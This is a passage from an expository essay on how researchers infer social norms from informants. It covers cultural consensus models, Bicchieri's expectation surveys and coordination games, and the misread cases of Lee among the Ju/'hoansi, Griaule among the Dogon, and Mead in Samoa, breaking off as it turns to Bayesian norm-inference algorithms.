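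The messaging study offers weak evidence of the same habit. Users gave slightly better answers about a single day two months earlier than about a single day two or four weeks earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but several users said that for such distant days they had just listed the people they usually talked to.

### What informants know about the usual pattern

Critics of the accuracy studies argued that this habit makes informants more useful. Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, used principles from the psychology of memory to predict which mistakes informants would make, and the data supported their predictions. They proposed using the "best" informants to learn about stable, long-term patterns, and the "worst" to learn the details of a particular event. If an uncle comes to dinner every Sunday but missed last week,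 a relative who knows the family well may wrongly report that he was there. A researcher can still learn from this mistake who usually comes.

Romney and Faust (1982), in *Predicting the Structure of a Communications Network from Recalled Data*, found some support for this in one of Bernard's own data sets. Observers had walked through the offices of a university programme every half hour for a week and noted who was talking to whom. Each of the 34 members then ranked the others by how much they had communicated that week. A single member's ranking correlated only weakly with the number of people each colleague had been seen talking to (0.37 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). When Romney and Faust combined all the rankings, the correlation rose to 0.74. Bernard's team had noticed something similar among the users of the messaging system, who as a group correctly identified the six most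 popular members.

A correlation of 0.74 still leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and pooling doesn't help a researcher who needs to know whether two particular people spoke on Tuesday. This matters less to someone studying norms, because a norm is closer to a standing pattern than to a single event.

Bilmes (1975), in *Misinformation in verbal accounts*, distinguishes reports of outside events from reports of social facts, such as the rules of a game, which depend on people's shared understanding. Everyone at a dinner can be wrong about whether an uncle was there, but it is much harder to see how all chess players could be wrong about how a bishop moves. Agreement among informants is therefore stronger evidence about a rule than about an event, provided that they are reporting the rule they actually follow.

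### Estimating answers without an answer key

Informants rarely agree completely, so a researcher also needs to know whom to believe. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller showed in *Predicting informant accuracy from patterns of recall among individuals* (1984) that they could largely predict which of Bernard's informants were accurate by using only the informants' rankings, not the records of behaviour. Bernard and colleagues replied that this method identifies the better informants in a group but doesn't show how good any of them is.

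Two years later, Romney, Weller and Batchelder turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Culture as Consensus*. The consensus model uses informants' answers to a list of questions to estimate both how much each informant knows and what the culturally correct answers are. It works because people who know the answers will agree, while those who don't will guess in different ways. For example, tennis players should agree with one another about tennis more than people who have never played.

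The model rests on three assumptions:

1. Every question has one correct answer, which is the same for all the informants.
2. Informants answer independently. Two of them match only because they know the answer or because a guess happens to come out that way.
3. Each informant has a fixed competence, meaning the probability that they know the answer to any given question. This implies that the questions are equally difficult.

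The simplest form of the model also assumes that an informant who doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question is equally likely to guess yes or no.

Suppose the visitor asks an aunt, an uncle and a cousin 100 yes-or-no questions about behaviour at the family's table. If both the aunt and the uncle know an answer, they agree. If either of them is guessing, they agree half the time by luck. Writing *A* and *U* for their competences, the share of questions on which they agree should therefore be

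*AU* + ½(1 − *AU*).

The visitor can double the observed agreement and subtract 1 to remove the effect of guessing. This leaves *AU*, the product of the two competences.

| Pair | Share of answers that match | Corrected for guessing | Competences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt and uncle | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 |
| Aunt and cousin | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 |
| Uncle and cousin | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 |

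To find the aunt's competence, the visitor multiplies the two corrected figures that involve her and divides by the one that doesn't. The uncle's and cousin's competences cancel out, leaving the square of hers, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. Her competence is the square root, 0.8. Dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 then gives 0.7 for the uncle and 0.6 for the cousin, so he has worked out all three competences without knowing the right answer to any question.

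With more informants, there are more pairs than competences to estimate. Ten people form 45 pairs, and the figures for those pairs will never fit the model exactly, so a computer calculates the ten competences that fit them best.

### Weighing the answers

The visitor can now estimate the correct answers. The aunt knows 80% of them and guesses half of the rest correctly, so she is right 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. The uncle is right 85% of the time, or about 5.7 to 1, and the cousin 80%, or 4 to 1.

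Suppose the aunt says that a guest may refuse a second helping, while the uncle and the cousin say that he may not. If the visitor had no opinion beforehand, he can multiply the odds for the uncle and the cousin, which gives about 22.7 to 1, and divide by the aunt's odds of 9 to 1. This gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 against the aunt, or a probability of about 72% that the uncle and the cousin are right.

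Romney and colleagues write the same calculation as a weighted vote. An informant with competence *D* gets a weight of ln[(1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*)], the natural logarithm of the odds that they are right. This gives the aunt 2.20 votes, the uncle 1.73 and the cousin 1.39. Together, the uncle and cousin outvote her with 3.12. She would outvote the pair only if her competence were above about 0.92.

The visitor would still risk giving insult by acting on a probability of 72%, so they should ask more people. Romney and colleagues calculated how many informants a researcher needs. For example, with nine informants whose competence averages 0.7, a researcher has at least a 95% chance of settling each yes-or-no question with 99% confidence. Surveys that measure how opinions vary need hundreds of people, but this model needs fewer because it is used to find one shared answer to each question.

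### How well the model works

Romney and colleagues first tried the model on a quiz whose answers they already knew. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. The competences they estimated from agreement alone had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the model identified 39 of the 40 correct answers. With answers from only four students, two strong and two weak, it still identified 37.

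Field evidence supports the same conclusion. James Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens of manioc, a root crop, and asked them what kind each plant was. When he repeated the test, the people who had agreed most with others also agreed most with their own earlier answers. Someone who was guessing would be unlikely to match both other people's answers and their own.

Researchers can also use the model to detect when informants may have no shared answer. Weller had asked people in a Guatemalan town to sort 27 diseases by whether they were contagious, and then by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. Many writers had described the hot–cold system as a common belief in Latin America. On contagion, the 24 informants had an average competence of 0.82, and all of them agreed that measles is contagious and arthritis is not. On hot and cold, they did not agree unanimously about any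 disease, and Romney and colleagues concluded that these informants had no coherent set of beliefs about it. An ethnographer who had asked only one confident healer might have missed this and recorded a whole system.

They reached this conclusion with factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying differences that could explain the pattern of agreement. If people differ only in how much they know, one factor should be several times larger than any other, and every informant should score positively on it. For contagion, the largest factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%. For hot and cold, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants scored negatively on the larger factor.

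### When agreement misleads

The student quiz produced one wrong answer because most students believed that an actor named Burton had starred in *Spartacus*. Romney and colleagues admit that they can never completely guard against such shared errors. If the question is about a norm, the shared error may be an official story, such as the horror that Trobrianders professed to Malinowski at sex within the clan. The consensus model would have rated the Trobrianders as highly competent and returned an absolute prohibition with near certainty.

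An informant who follows a different norm can also look ignorant under the model. Suppose a woman who married into the family knows her own parents' table manners perfectly, and they differ from this family's on half of the questions. If she answers by her parents' rules, she will match a fully competent relative half the time, which gives her a competence of zero after the correction for guessing. If half the informants had married in, the visitor would probably see a second large factor, a sign of two groups. But one or two such people among a dozen could easily pass for poor informants, so it is worth asking the lowest scorers where they grew up before discarding their answers.

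Informants who consult one another distort the estimates more. Suppose the cousin copies all the uncle's answers. The two now agree on all 100 questions, and each agrees with the aunt on 78. The same arithmetic gives the uncle and the cousin a competence of 1, and the aunt only 0.56. She is still the best informant, but the visitor would accept the others' answer whenever they disagreed with her. With three informants, the figures fit the model exactly, so he could not detect the mistake from them.

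People in a small community can hardly avoid discussing a researcher's questions. The researcher can interview everyone on the same day or change the order of the questions, but relatives will still have spent years telling one another how the family does things. *Cultural consensus theory* (2007) describes an informal version of the model that is easier to apply because it makes fewer assumptions, but using it doesn't make the informants' answers independent.

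Even a good overall fit doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct, since one question may be harder than the others or belong to a different subject. Romney and colleagues advise against relying heavily on any particular item. This is a problem for the visitor, who mostly wants the answer to a single question, when he may start eating.

### Approving, expecting and expecting approval

The consensus model is for shared knowledge. Romney and colleagues exclude personal preferences because there is no correct answer to whether someone likes a custom. But a question such as "Is it all right to start before the grandmother?" can easily elicit a preference. One relative may give her own opinion, another may describe what people in the family do, and a third may say what the others would think.

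An American study shows how much such answers can differ. Between 1930 and 1932 the sociologist Richard LaPierre drove 10,000 miles around the country with a Chinese couple. All 184 restaurants they visited served them, and only one of 67 hotels turned them away. He later wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 92% said no. The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who had served the couple, and having a white companion may have helped the couple. Even so, someone who only travelled with them would have inferred that there was no rule against Chinese guests, despite the strict one that the letters suggested.

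Bicchieri's survey questions are designed to keep the different answers apart. At the dinner table, they would become:

- Do you think people should wait for the grandmother? (a personal opinion)
- How many of your relatives do wait? (an empirical expectation)
- How many of your relatives think people should wait? (a normative expectation)

Bicchieri also asks whether people would behave differently if their expectations changed, so the visitor might ask the grandson whether he would still wait if his cousins stopped waiting.

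| Relatives who think people should wait | Relatives who expect others to wait | Relatives who expect others to think people should wait | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | A norm that the family supports |
| 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | A norm that survives through pluralistic ignorance |
| 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | A habit or a convention |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | A norm that people believe in but expect others to break |

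A visitor who asked only for personal opinions could not tell a family that dislikes its own norm from one that merely has a habit. If he asked only what others do, the first three families would look alike.

In a family with pluralistic ignorance, informants can agree closely about one another's opinions and all be wrong, as the Oregon landlords were. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, found the same pattern at Princeton University. Students said they were less comfortable with the amount of drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards what they had thought was the general view, but the women's did not.

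One objection to such findings is that people may describe themselves to researchers as more respectable than they are. If every student understated their own comfort with drinking, the survey would show the same gap even if students had judged one another accurately.

An experiment in Saudi Arabia is harder to explain this way. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. A large majority privately said yes, and most of the men underestimated how many of the others agreed. The economists then told half the men the true figure. When they offered every man the chance to sign his wife up for a job-matching service, 32% of those who knew the figure accepted, compared with 23% of the rest. Some men had apparently held back because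 of what they thought others would think. The norm was still real by Bicchieri's definition, because mistaken expectations can sustain a norm as well as correct ones.

### Paying people to guess

Guessing what others think takes effort, and people may not bother, or may just repeat their own opinion. Experimenters therefore often pay for accurate guesses. Bicchieri and her co-workers ask everyone privately what people should do, then ask them to guess how the others answered, and pay those who guess correctly. If most people guess wrongly in the same direction, the researchers have found pluralistic ignorance.

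The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, identify norms in a single step. Participants read about a situation and several possible actions, then rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches the one that most others in the session chose, whether or not it reflects their own opinion. At the visitor's table, a grandson who privately thinks the waiting rule is silly would still rate an early start as inappropriate, because he expects his relatives to rate it that way.

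Krupka and Weber tested whether such ratings predict behaviour. In a dictator game, one participant decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In one version, the decider starts with $10 and can give some away. In another, each person starts with $5 and the decider can give or take. Either way, a selfish decider can finish with all $10. But raters considered taking the other person's $5 more inappropriate than giving nothing, and the people who played the game were less selfish in the version where getting all $10 meant taking. A theory that people care only about the final amounts can't explain this difference.

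This method measures what people expect others to say, which is close to a normative expectation but not the same. Participants who have never thought about a situation can still earn money by choosing the obvious rating, and researchers also ask language models to predict average ratings. Participants can earn just as much by agreeing on a rule that people profess but don't follow as on one they do follow. A group of Trobrianders playing for money would all have rated an affair within the clan as very inappropriate, even those who were having one, and all would have been paid.

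The payment also depends on who the other participants are. If some follow one custom and others follow another, each person has to guess which group is larger, and the most common rating may hide the split. Krupka and Weber's participants answered anonymously and had no reason to care about one another afterwards. The visitor, by contrast, would be asking relatives who eat together every night, and offering them money for their opinion of the grandmother's privileges might itself be socially inappropriate.

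## Cases in which outsiders inferred the wrong norm

Informants who all agree can still mislead an outsider if they are all in on the same joke. This happened to the anthropologist Richard Lee, who lived among the Ju/'hoansi some years before Wiessner began recording their conversations. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), Lee explains that he could not share his food because doing so would have disturbed the hunting and gathering he was studying. He kept a two-month supply of canned goods while they rarely had more than a day's food, and they often accused him of being stingy.

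### The Christmas ox

At the end of his stay, Lee wanted to thank the Ju/'hoansi with a feast. He bought the largest ox he could find, which weighed about 1,200 pounds, and worked out that it would provide at least four pounds of meat for each of the 150 guests.

The complaints began the next day. A woman named Ben!a called the ox a bag of bones and asked whether he expected people to eat the horns. A man named /gaugo said they would go to bed with their stomachs rumbling instead of dancing. Lee suspected they were teasing him and decided to ask someone impartial. But Halingisi, a cattle owner from the neighbouring Tswana people, told him in confidence that the ox was far too thin. Tomazo, one of Lee's most reliable informants, explained at length how much his people craved fat. Then an old man with a reputation for fierceness warned that so little meat could start a fight. Lee had recorded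 many quarrels over meat, so he took this seriously. He looked for a second animal, couldn't find one, and thought of spending Christmas alone in the bush.

On Christmas morning, /gaugo cut into the ox's breast and exposed about two inches of fat. When Lee pointed this out, /gaugo replied, "You call that fat?", and everyone but Lee rolled on the ground laughing. They danced and ate for two days and nights, and nobody went hungry or started a fight.

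Lee had taken the mockery as a sincere judgment of his gift. Several days later, he asked Hakekgose, a Tswana man who had grown up among the Ju/'hoansi, why they had tried so hard to belittle it. Hakekgose said they complained about every kill, even with their mouths full of meat. Lee asked whether they treated only outsiders this way, and Hakekgose said they did it to one another too.

/gaugo then described the custom. A successful hunter sits down in silence until someone asks what he saw, and answers that he is no good at hunting and saw only a tiny animal. The people who go with him to fetch the meat complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. The hunter has to agree, and may suggest leaving most of it for the hyenas. Tomazo explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, so the others call his meat worthless to "cool his heart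 and make him gentle." Lee asked why Tomazo hadn't told him this before, and Tomazo said that Lee had never asked.

Lee made this mistake because he interpreted the insults by his own norms, under which people thank a giver and criticise a gift only if something is wrong with it. He and his wife could both see that the ox was huge. But because he treated the insults as information about the ox, he tried to check them by asking more people about it, and they all kept up the joke. He would have learned more by asking how people talked about anyone else's meat. Tired of the wisecracks, he once gave the right reply by accident, belittling himself much as a Ju/'hoansi hunter would. He announced that he was a poor, blind man and that they would eat the ox anyway. Ben!a then offered him a rare word of comfort, saying that the bones would make good soup.

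Wiessner's records of people mocking big shots and hardly ever praising generosity support what Lee learned about the custom. It is less clear why people applied it to him so thoroughly. Lee thought they were responding to his own arrogance. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he had sometimes cut off people who didn't cooperate. He understood them to be telling him that no act is totally generous. But nobody in his account mentions the tobacco, and Hakekgose and /gaugo described treatment that any hunter receives. The old man's warning of a fight went further than the insults /gaugo described, which gives Lee's interpretation some support.

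### Griaule's account of the Dogon

Lee discovered his mistake within weeks because the people who had fooled him also explained the joke. The French ethnographer Marcel Griaule never received such a correction. He studied the Dogon, who farm along the Bandiagara cliffs in Mali, from 1931 until his death in 1956. His *Dieu d'eau* (1948) recounts 32 conversations with a blind elder named Ogotemmêli, who told him that the Dogon followed a creation myth when they built houses, cultivated fields, wove and worked iron. *Le renard pâle* (1965), which his colleague Germaine Dieterlen completed, describes a more elaborate system based on a different myth. If Griaule was right, many details of Dogon life had deep reasons that only initiates knew, and he estimated that initiates made up 15% of the population.

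The Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek started fieldwork in the area in 1979 and returned eight times over the next ten years. He chose Tireli, a village close enough to Griaule's base at Sanga to share many of its customs, but far enough to avoid most of its tourists and researchers. In *Dogon Restudied* (1991), van Beek reports that his informants had never heard of either creation myth. They did not base the layout of their houses or fields on the human body, contrary to what Griaule had said, and they did most of their farming without reference to religion. Griaule had also credited the Dogon with knowing that Sirius is a double star, although its companion is invisible to the naked eye. Van Beek's informants knew Sirius as the hunter's star but did not know that it was double.

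The Dogon did have secrets, but they were shameful ones, such as old quarrels and suspicions of witchcraft. Their ritual specialists memorized texts that everyone else already knew in part. Van Beek had expected to find at least fragments of the myths, and he points out that confirming Griaule's account would have been a greater coup than disproving it.

Van Beek's results are hard to explain by change over time. Griaule and his colleagues had published descriptions of Dogon masks, marriages and festivals before the Second World War, and van Beek found that most of these were still accurate. If change were the cause, the missing myths would have had to disappear without trace while the public customs survived.

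### How the questions may have shaped the answers

Van Beek thinks Griaule and his informants built up the system together over years of interviews, and that most of them more or less believed it. He does not accuse Griaule of forgery. Griaule made short trips, knew little of the language, and relied on interpreters and a few informants, whom he usually paid. He also asked leading questions, such as "Who comes to drink the blood of the sacrifice?", which assumes that somebody does. The Dogon value harmony and respect for seniority, and van Beek says they are very slow to correct one another. They had even more reason not to contradict a forceful white man under colonial rule. Charles Briggs at least got no answers when he asked the wrong questions in Córdova, whereas Griaule kept getting more.

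Griaule's study of insects shows how this could happen. He showed informants insects he had collected and expected a separate name for each species. According to van Beek, the Dogon distinguish two varieties of dung beetle, red and black. Griaule recorded 24, including one that wallows only in the dung of grey horses. Van Beek had a similar experience when he showed people a chart of about 400 colours and asked for simple colour words. They invented a name for every colour, partly because they thought they should be able to and partly because it was fun.

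Much of *Le renard pâle* came from a man named Ambara. The ethnographer Denise Paulme, who had worked with him before the war, found his descriptions of customs fairly accurate, but other villagers rarely confirmed his interpretations. Ambara also knew Bible stories from a Protestant mission. In the book, a spirit called Nommo is tied upright to a tree with his arms outstretched, suffers thirst, dies and comes back to life. Van Beek was astonished that Griaule and Dieterlen had never noted the resemblance to the crucifixion. Griaule was unlikely to look for foreign influences because, as Politika describes, he had chosen the Dogon as a people whose traditions had supposedly remained unchanged for centuries. The Dogon readily adopted outside stories. Van Beek heard them tell the biblical story of Noah's drunkenness to explain why white people were rich, and they insisted that the story was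 Dogon.

Van Beek's explanation of the double star is more speculative. Amadingué, an interpreter who had worked with Griaule's team, told him that Ambara had talked only about stars of different "generations", meaning visible neighbours of Sirius. Van Beek thinks that Griaule, who had studied astronomy in Paris, turned these into an invisible companion. Griaule's surviving informants disagreed about which star Ambara had meant, but all said they had learned about it from Griaule.

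### Replies to van Beek

The journal printed seven comments alongside van Beek's article. Rogier Bedaux objected that failing to get the same information fifty years later does not show that Griaule's was wrong at the time. He also complained that van Beek had not explained why Tireli should count as typical or described the lives of his main informants. Mary Douglas thought *Dieu d'eau* was obviously one brilliant man's speculation. She still found it more plausible that some Dogon had esoteric knowledge than that none did, and wanted to know whom van Beek had asked.

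Her question matters because a fieldworker can easily miss rare knowledge. If van Beek had asked 20 randomly chosen people, and 15% of the Dogon knew the myths, as Griaule estimated, there would be only a 4% chance that none of the 20 knew them. Another critic, Dirk Lettens, inferred from Griaule's text that the share was nearer 5%, which would raise the chance to 36%. A fieldworker who sought out ritual experts could be much more likely to find someone who knew the myths, but even an expert might deny knowing a secret. A courteous informant who sensed van Beek's doubts might also have denied knowing the myths, just as others had supplied them to please Griaule.

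Evidence from other people makes these explanations less likely. Jacky Bouju, who had spent ten years among the Dogon, counted 19 differences between van Beek's findings and Griaule's and confirmed 17 of them. An old priest and several hunters had patiently gone through the facts in *Le renard pâle* with him and recognised none of them. Paul Lane, an archaeologist who worked around Sanga in the early 1980s, found little sign that a single system of symbols ordered daily life there. Van Beek also spoke to people who had worked with Griaule's circle and so had less reason to hide the myths from him. They were especially keen to point out contradictions in the myths.

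The anthropologist Luc de Heusch defended Griaule more directly, and Van Beek (1992) answers two of his arguments in *Myth as science fiction, a reply to De Heusch*. De Heusch suggested that a people's rituals can contain a hidden myth that nobody tells as a story. Van Beek replies that Griaule got his myths from interviews rather than starting from the rituals. De Heusch also argued that the informants who named the beetles were following Dogon principles of classification. Van Beek agrees that they used Dogon words and ideas, but says that other Dogon roared with laughter when they heard the names.

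The two creation myths also contradict each other. Dieterlen attributed them to different stages of initiation, but in *Haunting Griaule* (2004), van Beek argues that they differ too much for that. De Heusch may be right that the books show what inventive Dogon thinkers could do with their traditions, but it doesn't follow that Ogotemmêli's neighbours knew his reasons for building a house a certain way or held one another to them as a standard.

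### Ideals and conduct in Samoa

The dispute over Margaret Mead's work in Samoa concerned a norm that people openly professed. Mead, an American anthropologist, did fieldwork in American Samoa in 1925 and 1926, mostly on the island of Ta'ū. Her bestseller *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928) described a society with little anxiety about sex before marriage. Derek Freeman, an anthropologist who first went to Samoa in 1940, attacked her account in a 1983 book, arguing that Samoans placed great emphasis on virginity and that Mead had been badly mistaken.

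Mead and Freeman were partly using different kinds of evidence. In *The "Fateful Hoaxing" of Margaret Mead* (2013), Paul Shankman notes that Mead collected data on 25 adolescent girls and recorded over 40% of them as sexually active. That figure doesn't by itself show whether their families approved, and Freeman's evidence that Samoans prized virginity doesn't show how many girls lived up to the ideal. Malama Meleisea and Penelope Schoeffel, of the National University of Samoa, make this distinction between conduct and ideals in a comment on Shankman's article.

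| | What unmarried girls did | What others expected of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mead | Many had sex | People accepted it, except for a few girls of high rank |
| Freeman | They mostly lived up to the ideal | Virginity |
| Meleisea and Schoeffel | Mead's data are probably accurate | Virginity, because family honour depended on it |

The disagreement is partly about which girls the ideal of virginity covered. Mead wrote that high-ranking chiefs could appoint a *taupou*, a ceremonial virgin whom the whole village guarded. Shankman told the BBC that this system applied only to the top of Samoan society, according to the University of Colorado's *sex lies and videotape* (2009). Meleisea and Schoeffel add that Samoans began adopting Protestant Christianity in the 1830s, and that the old ideal of aristocratic virginity gradually merged with the Christian demand that all unmarried girls be chaste.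 By the time Mead arrived, therefore, the ideal probably extended well beyond the *taupou*, even if many girls didn't follow it.

They also say that Samoans are uncomfortable with gaps between ideals and reality and prefer not to mention them. An ethnographer who asked respected elders about the rules could therefore reach very different conclusions from one who asked girls what they did. There was a similar gap among the Trobrianders who condemned affairs within the clan while boasting of their own.

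### Was Mead the victim of a hoax?

Freeman later claimed to have found the source of Mead's error. In 1987 a film crew recorded an interview with Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, then 86, who had travelled with Mead for ten days in 1926. She said that she and her friend Fofoa had jokingly told Mead that they spent their nights with boys, and that Mead had believed them. Freeman dated the joke to the evening of 13 March 1926 and argued that it had misled Mead about the whole of Samoa. Freeman (2000) cites as confirmation Mead's account of the trip, where she writes of receiving the "whispered confidences" of Samoan girls. But Mead may have been referring to the adolescents she had been studying for months.

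Shankman examined the three interviews in Freeman's archive. They filled more than 140 handwritten pages, of which Freeman had published less than one. The first interviewer was Galea'i Poumele, a senior official and Fofoa's son, who believed that Mead had insulted his mother. He asked Fa'apua'a whether Mead had ever questioned her and Fofoa about their nights, "and did you ever joke about this?" Later he asked whether Mead had wanted to know if they had sex with boys, and she answered, "Absolutely not." In the second interview, she said no when asked whether she had told Mead that girls made love with many young men before marriage, and Freeman left out both answers.

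Poumele also misled her about what Mead had written, telling her that Mead had described the two friends as going out all night, every night, and she called Mead a liar. Her memory was unreliable too. She recalled seeing Mead during Mead's return visit to Samoa in 1971, but she was living in Hawaii then, and she gave two different islands as the place where the joke happened.

The best evidence against the claim that Mead was hoaxed comes from her own papers. The anthropologist Martin Orans searched her field notes and found no information he could trace to Fa'apua'a. Fa'apua'a was also a *taupou*, or ceremonial virgin. If Mead had believed that Fa'apua'a spent her nights with boys, she should have reported that *taupou* had lovers, but she kept writing that they were chaste.

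The historian Peter Hempenstall agrees that the interviews don't support Freeman's confident claim, but thinks Shankman overstates the case against it. The women might have joked about other girls' behaviour while denying anything about their own, and an idea could have influenced Mead's book without appearing in her notes under anyone's name. Unasa Leulu Va'a, who translated the first interview and conducted the other two, still believed that the women had misled her. Shankman replies that Fa'apua'a denied giving Mead information about adolescent girls, but if her memory was as poor as he argues, her denials are weak evidence too. The women may have told Mead such a joke, but Freeman had no good grounds for treating it as the source of her conclusions.

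Mead could still have been wrong about Samoan norms even if she was not hoaxed. *Review of Freeman on Mead* (Konner, 2010) credits other ethnographers of Samoa with having already found and corrected her mistakes.

### How the mistakes happened

The three cases show a few ways an outsider can infer the wrong norm. In each case, the researcher could have made a simple check.

| Mistake | Example | A possible check |
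|---|---|---|
| Reading a sanction through one's own norms | Lee took customary insults as complaints about the ox | Ask whether people treat one another this way |
| Relying on a few favoured informants | Griaule trusted Ogotemmêli and Ambara, and Freeman trusted Fa'apua'a | Ask people who don't work with the researcher |
| Asking leading questions | Griaule asked who drinks the blood, and Poumele asked about joking | Ask an open question first, and later suggest the opposite |
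| Taking an ideal for practice | Freeman inferred conduct from the value Samoans placed on virginity | Collect particular cases |
| Taking practice for approval | Mead treated common conduct as accepted conduct | Find out who hides it, and from whom |

Some of these explanations have stronger evidence than others. The people who had mocked Lee explained the custom to him themselves, while van Beek had to reconstruct interviews from decades before he arrived. Freeman accused Mead of trusting two women's jokes, but he made the same kind of mistake by relying on one woman's answers to leading questions.

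Outsiders can also underestimate or overestimate how serious a sanction is. Jean Briggs took the Utku's shunning for peace and quiet, whereas Lee took routine teasing for a serious complaint. A rule like "always assume that people are angrier than they seem" would have helped Briggs but misled Lee further.

### What a restudy cannot settle

When a second researcher finds something different, the first may have been wrong, but the two may also have studied different people or different times. Van Beek did his fieldwork in Tireli, more than thirty years after Griaule's conversations with Ogotemmêli in Sanga. Freeman reached Samoa 14 years after Mead left. Shankman points out that in a 1948 thesis Freeman described the *taupou* system as "virtually defunct" in Western Samoa, a different territory from the one where Mead had worked. Freeman later argued that the system was intact before, during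 and after her visit.

An earlier study can also change what a later one finds. In one Dogon village, people told van Beek that their ancestors had known of a special star, but when he inquired further, he traced the story to Griaule. If he had recorded it as an independent tradition, he would have counted Griaule's influence as evidence that Griaule was right. Other Dogon told him they saw no point in his research because all the books about them had already been written.

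A restudy is more convincing when it reproduces some of the earlier findings and not others, as van Beek's did, because a general change in the society or a hostile researcher would probably have affected both. Even then, nobody can now hear what Griaule asked Ogotemmêli. The anthropologist Claude Meillassoux complained that Griaule's school published short translated quotations mixed with paraphrase and commentary, instead of full transcripts in the original language, so readers could hardly tell the informants' ideas from the anthropologists'. Freeman, by contrast, left his interviews to a university library, including the answers he had omitted, so Shankman could check them without having to find anyone who remembered 1926.

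## Algorithms that infer norms from behaviour and sanctions

Readers of Griaule's books cannot see how he got from his informants' answers to his conclusions. A norm-inference algorithm is easier to check, because its designers have to state which norms it considers, how probable each one is before any observations, and how much each observation counts. Many of these algorithms use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, which the visitor at the family dinners could also apply on paper.

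### The eldest eats first, in numbers

The visitor compares three explanations: the family has a norm that the eldest eats first, the grandmother eats first out of habit, or who eats first is a matter of chance. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Before the first meal, the visitor assigns prior probabilities of 0.1 to the norm, 0.1 to the habit and 0.8 to neither. He also assumes that the eldest eats first at 95% of meals if there is a norm or a habit, and at 50% if there is neither.

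She then eats first at eight meals in a row. For each explanation, the visitor multiplies the prior probability by the chance of seeing eight such meals if that explanation is true. He divides each result by the sum of the three, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

At the ninth meal, a cousin eats before her. The visitor assumes that somebody would reproach the cousin with probability 0.4 if there is a norm, and with probability 0.02 if there isn't, since someone might just be in a bad mood.

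| Step | Norm | Habit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Chance of eight such meals | 0.95⁸ = 0.6634 | 0.95⁸ = 0.6634 | 0.5⁸ = 0.0039 |
| Prior × chance | 0.0663 | 0.0663 | 0.0031 |
| **Probability after eight meals** | **0.49** | **0.49** | **0.02** |
| Chance that someone eats early | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Previous probability × chance | 0.0244 | 0.0244 | 0.0115 |
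| **Probability after the early start** | **0.40** | **0.40** | **0.19** |
| Chance of a reproach | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Previous probability × chance | 0.162 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| **Probability after a reproach** | **0.93** | **0.05** | **0.02** |
| Chance of silence | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Previous probability × chance | 0.243 | 0.397 | 0.187 |
| **Probability after silence** | **0.29** | **0.48** | **0.23** |

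After eight meals, the visitor can be almost sure that the order isn't chance, but he still can't tell whether it is a norm or a habit. Both explanations predict such meals equally well, so even after a thousand of them each explanation would have a probability of 0.5.

A single reproach separates the two, because it is twenty times as likely if there is a norm as if there isn't. Silence is weaker evidence, since the family would let the cousin's early start pass 60% of the time even if there were a norm. Before anyone reacts, the visitor should expect silence, because the chance of a reproach is only about 17%.

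### Shared norms and private wants

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a traveller in a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray across the room to return it. That person may like returning trays, or there may be a norm of returning them. To separate these explanations, Tan and Ong treat wants as belonging to individuals and norms as constraints that everyone in the place shares.

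This makes evidence from different people more valuable than repeated evidence from one person. Suppose that one person in five would always return a tray for private reasons, and that nine in ten always would if there were a norm. One stranger returning a tray is then 4.5 times as likely with a norm as without one. Three strangers all returning their trays is about 91 times as likely, because without a norm all three would need private reasons to do so. But if the same man returns his tray three days running, the figure is still 4.5, since one private reason would explain all three days. The visitor's calculation ignores this problem by treating eight dinners as eight separate pieces of evidence, although the same grandmother sat at every one.

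Tan and Ong tested whether people reason in this way. They recruited 200 Americans online and showed them two illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table while a stranger watches. In the other, someone drops crumpled paper in the street. Some participants estimated how likely people were to act or object, with and without a norm. Tan and Ong fed these estimates into their models and compared the results with what other participants inferred about the norm and the characters' desires.

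Participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after they saw someone break it, and more likely again if the onlooker then objected. Tan and Ong's favoured model, in which norms affect both what people want and what they do, had an average correlation of 0.94 with participants' judgments. A version that left out what people want had correlations of only 0.38 in the tray case and 0.46 in the litter case.

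The experiment shows that the model describes how people reason, but not that this reasoning leads to the right answer. Participants also had an easy task, because Tan and Ong named the norm and asked how likely it was to exist. Many were sure it existed before anyone in the story had done anything. Tan and Ong set aside mere regularities because, they argue, people can learn those by observation alone, but the dinner visitor's main difficulty is telling norms from regularities.

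### Inferring rules without sanctions

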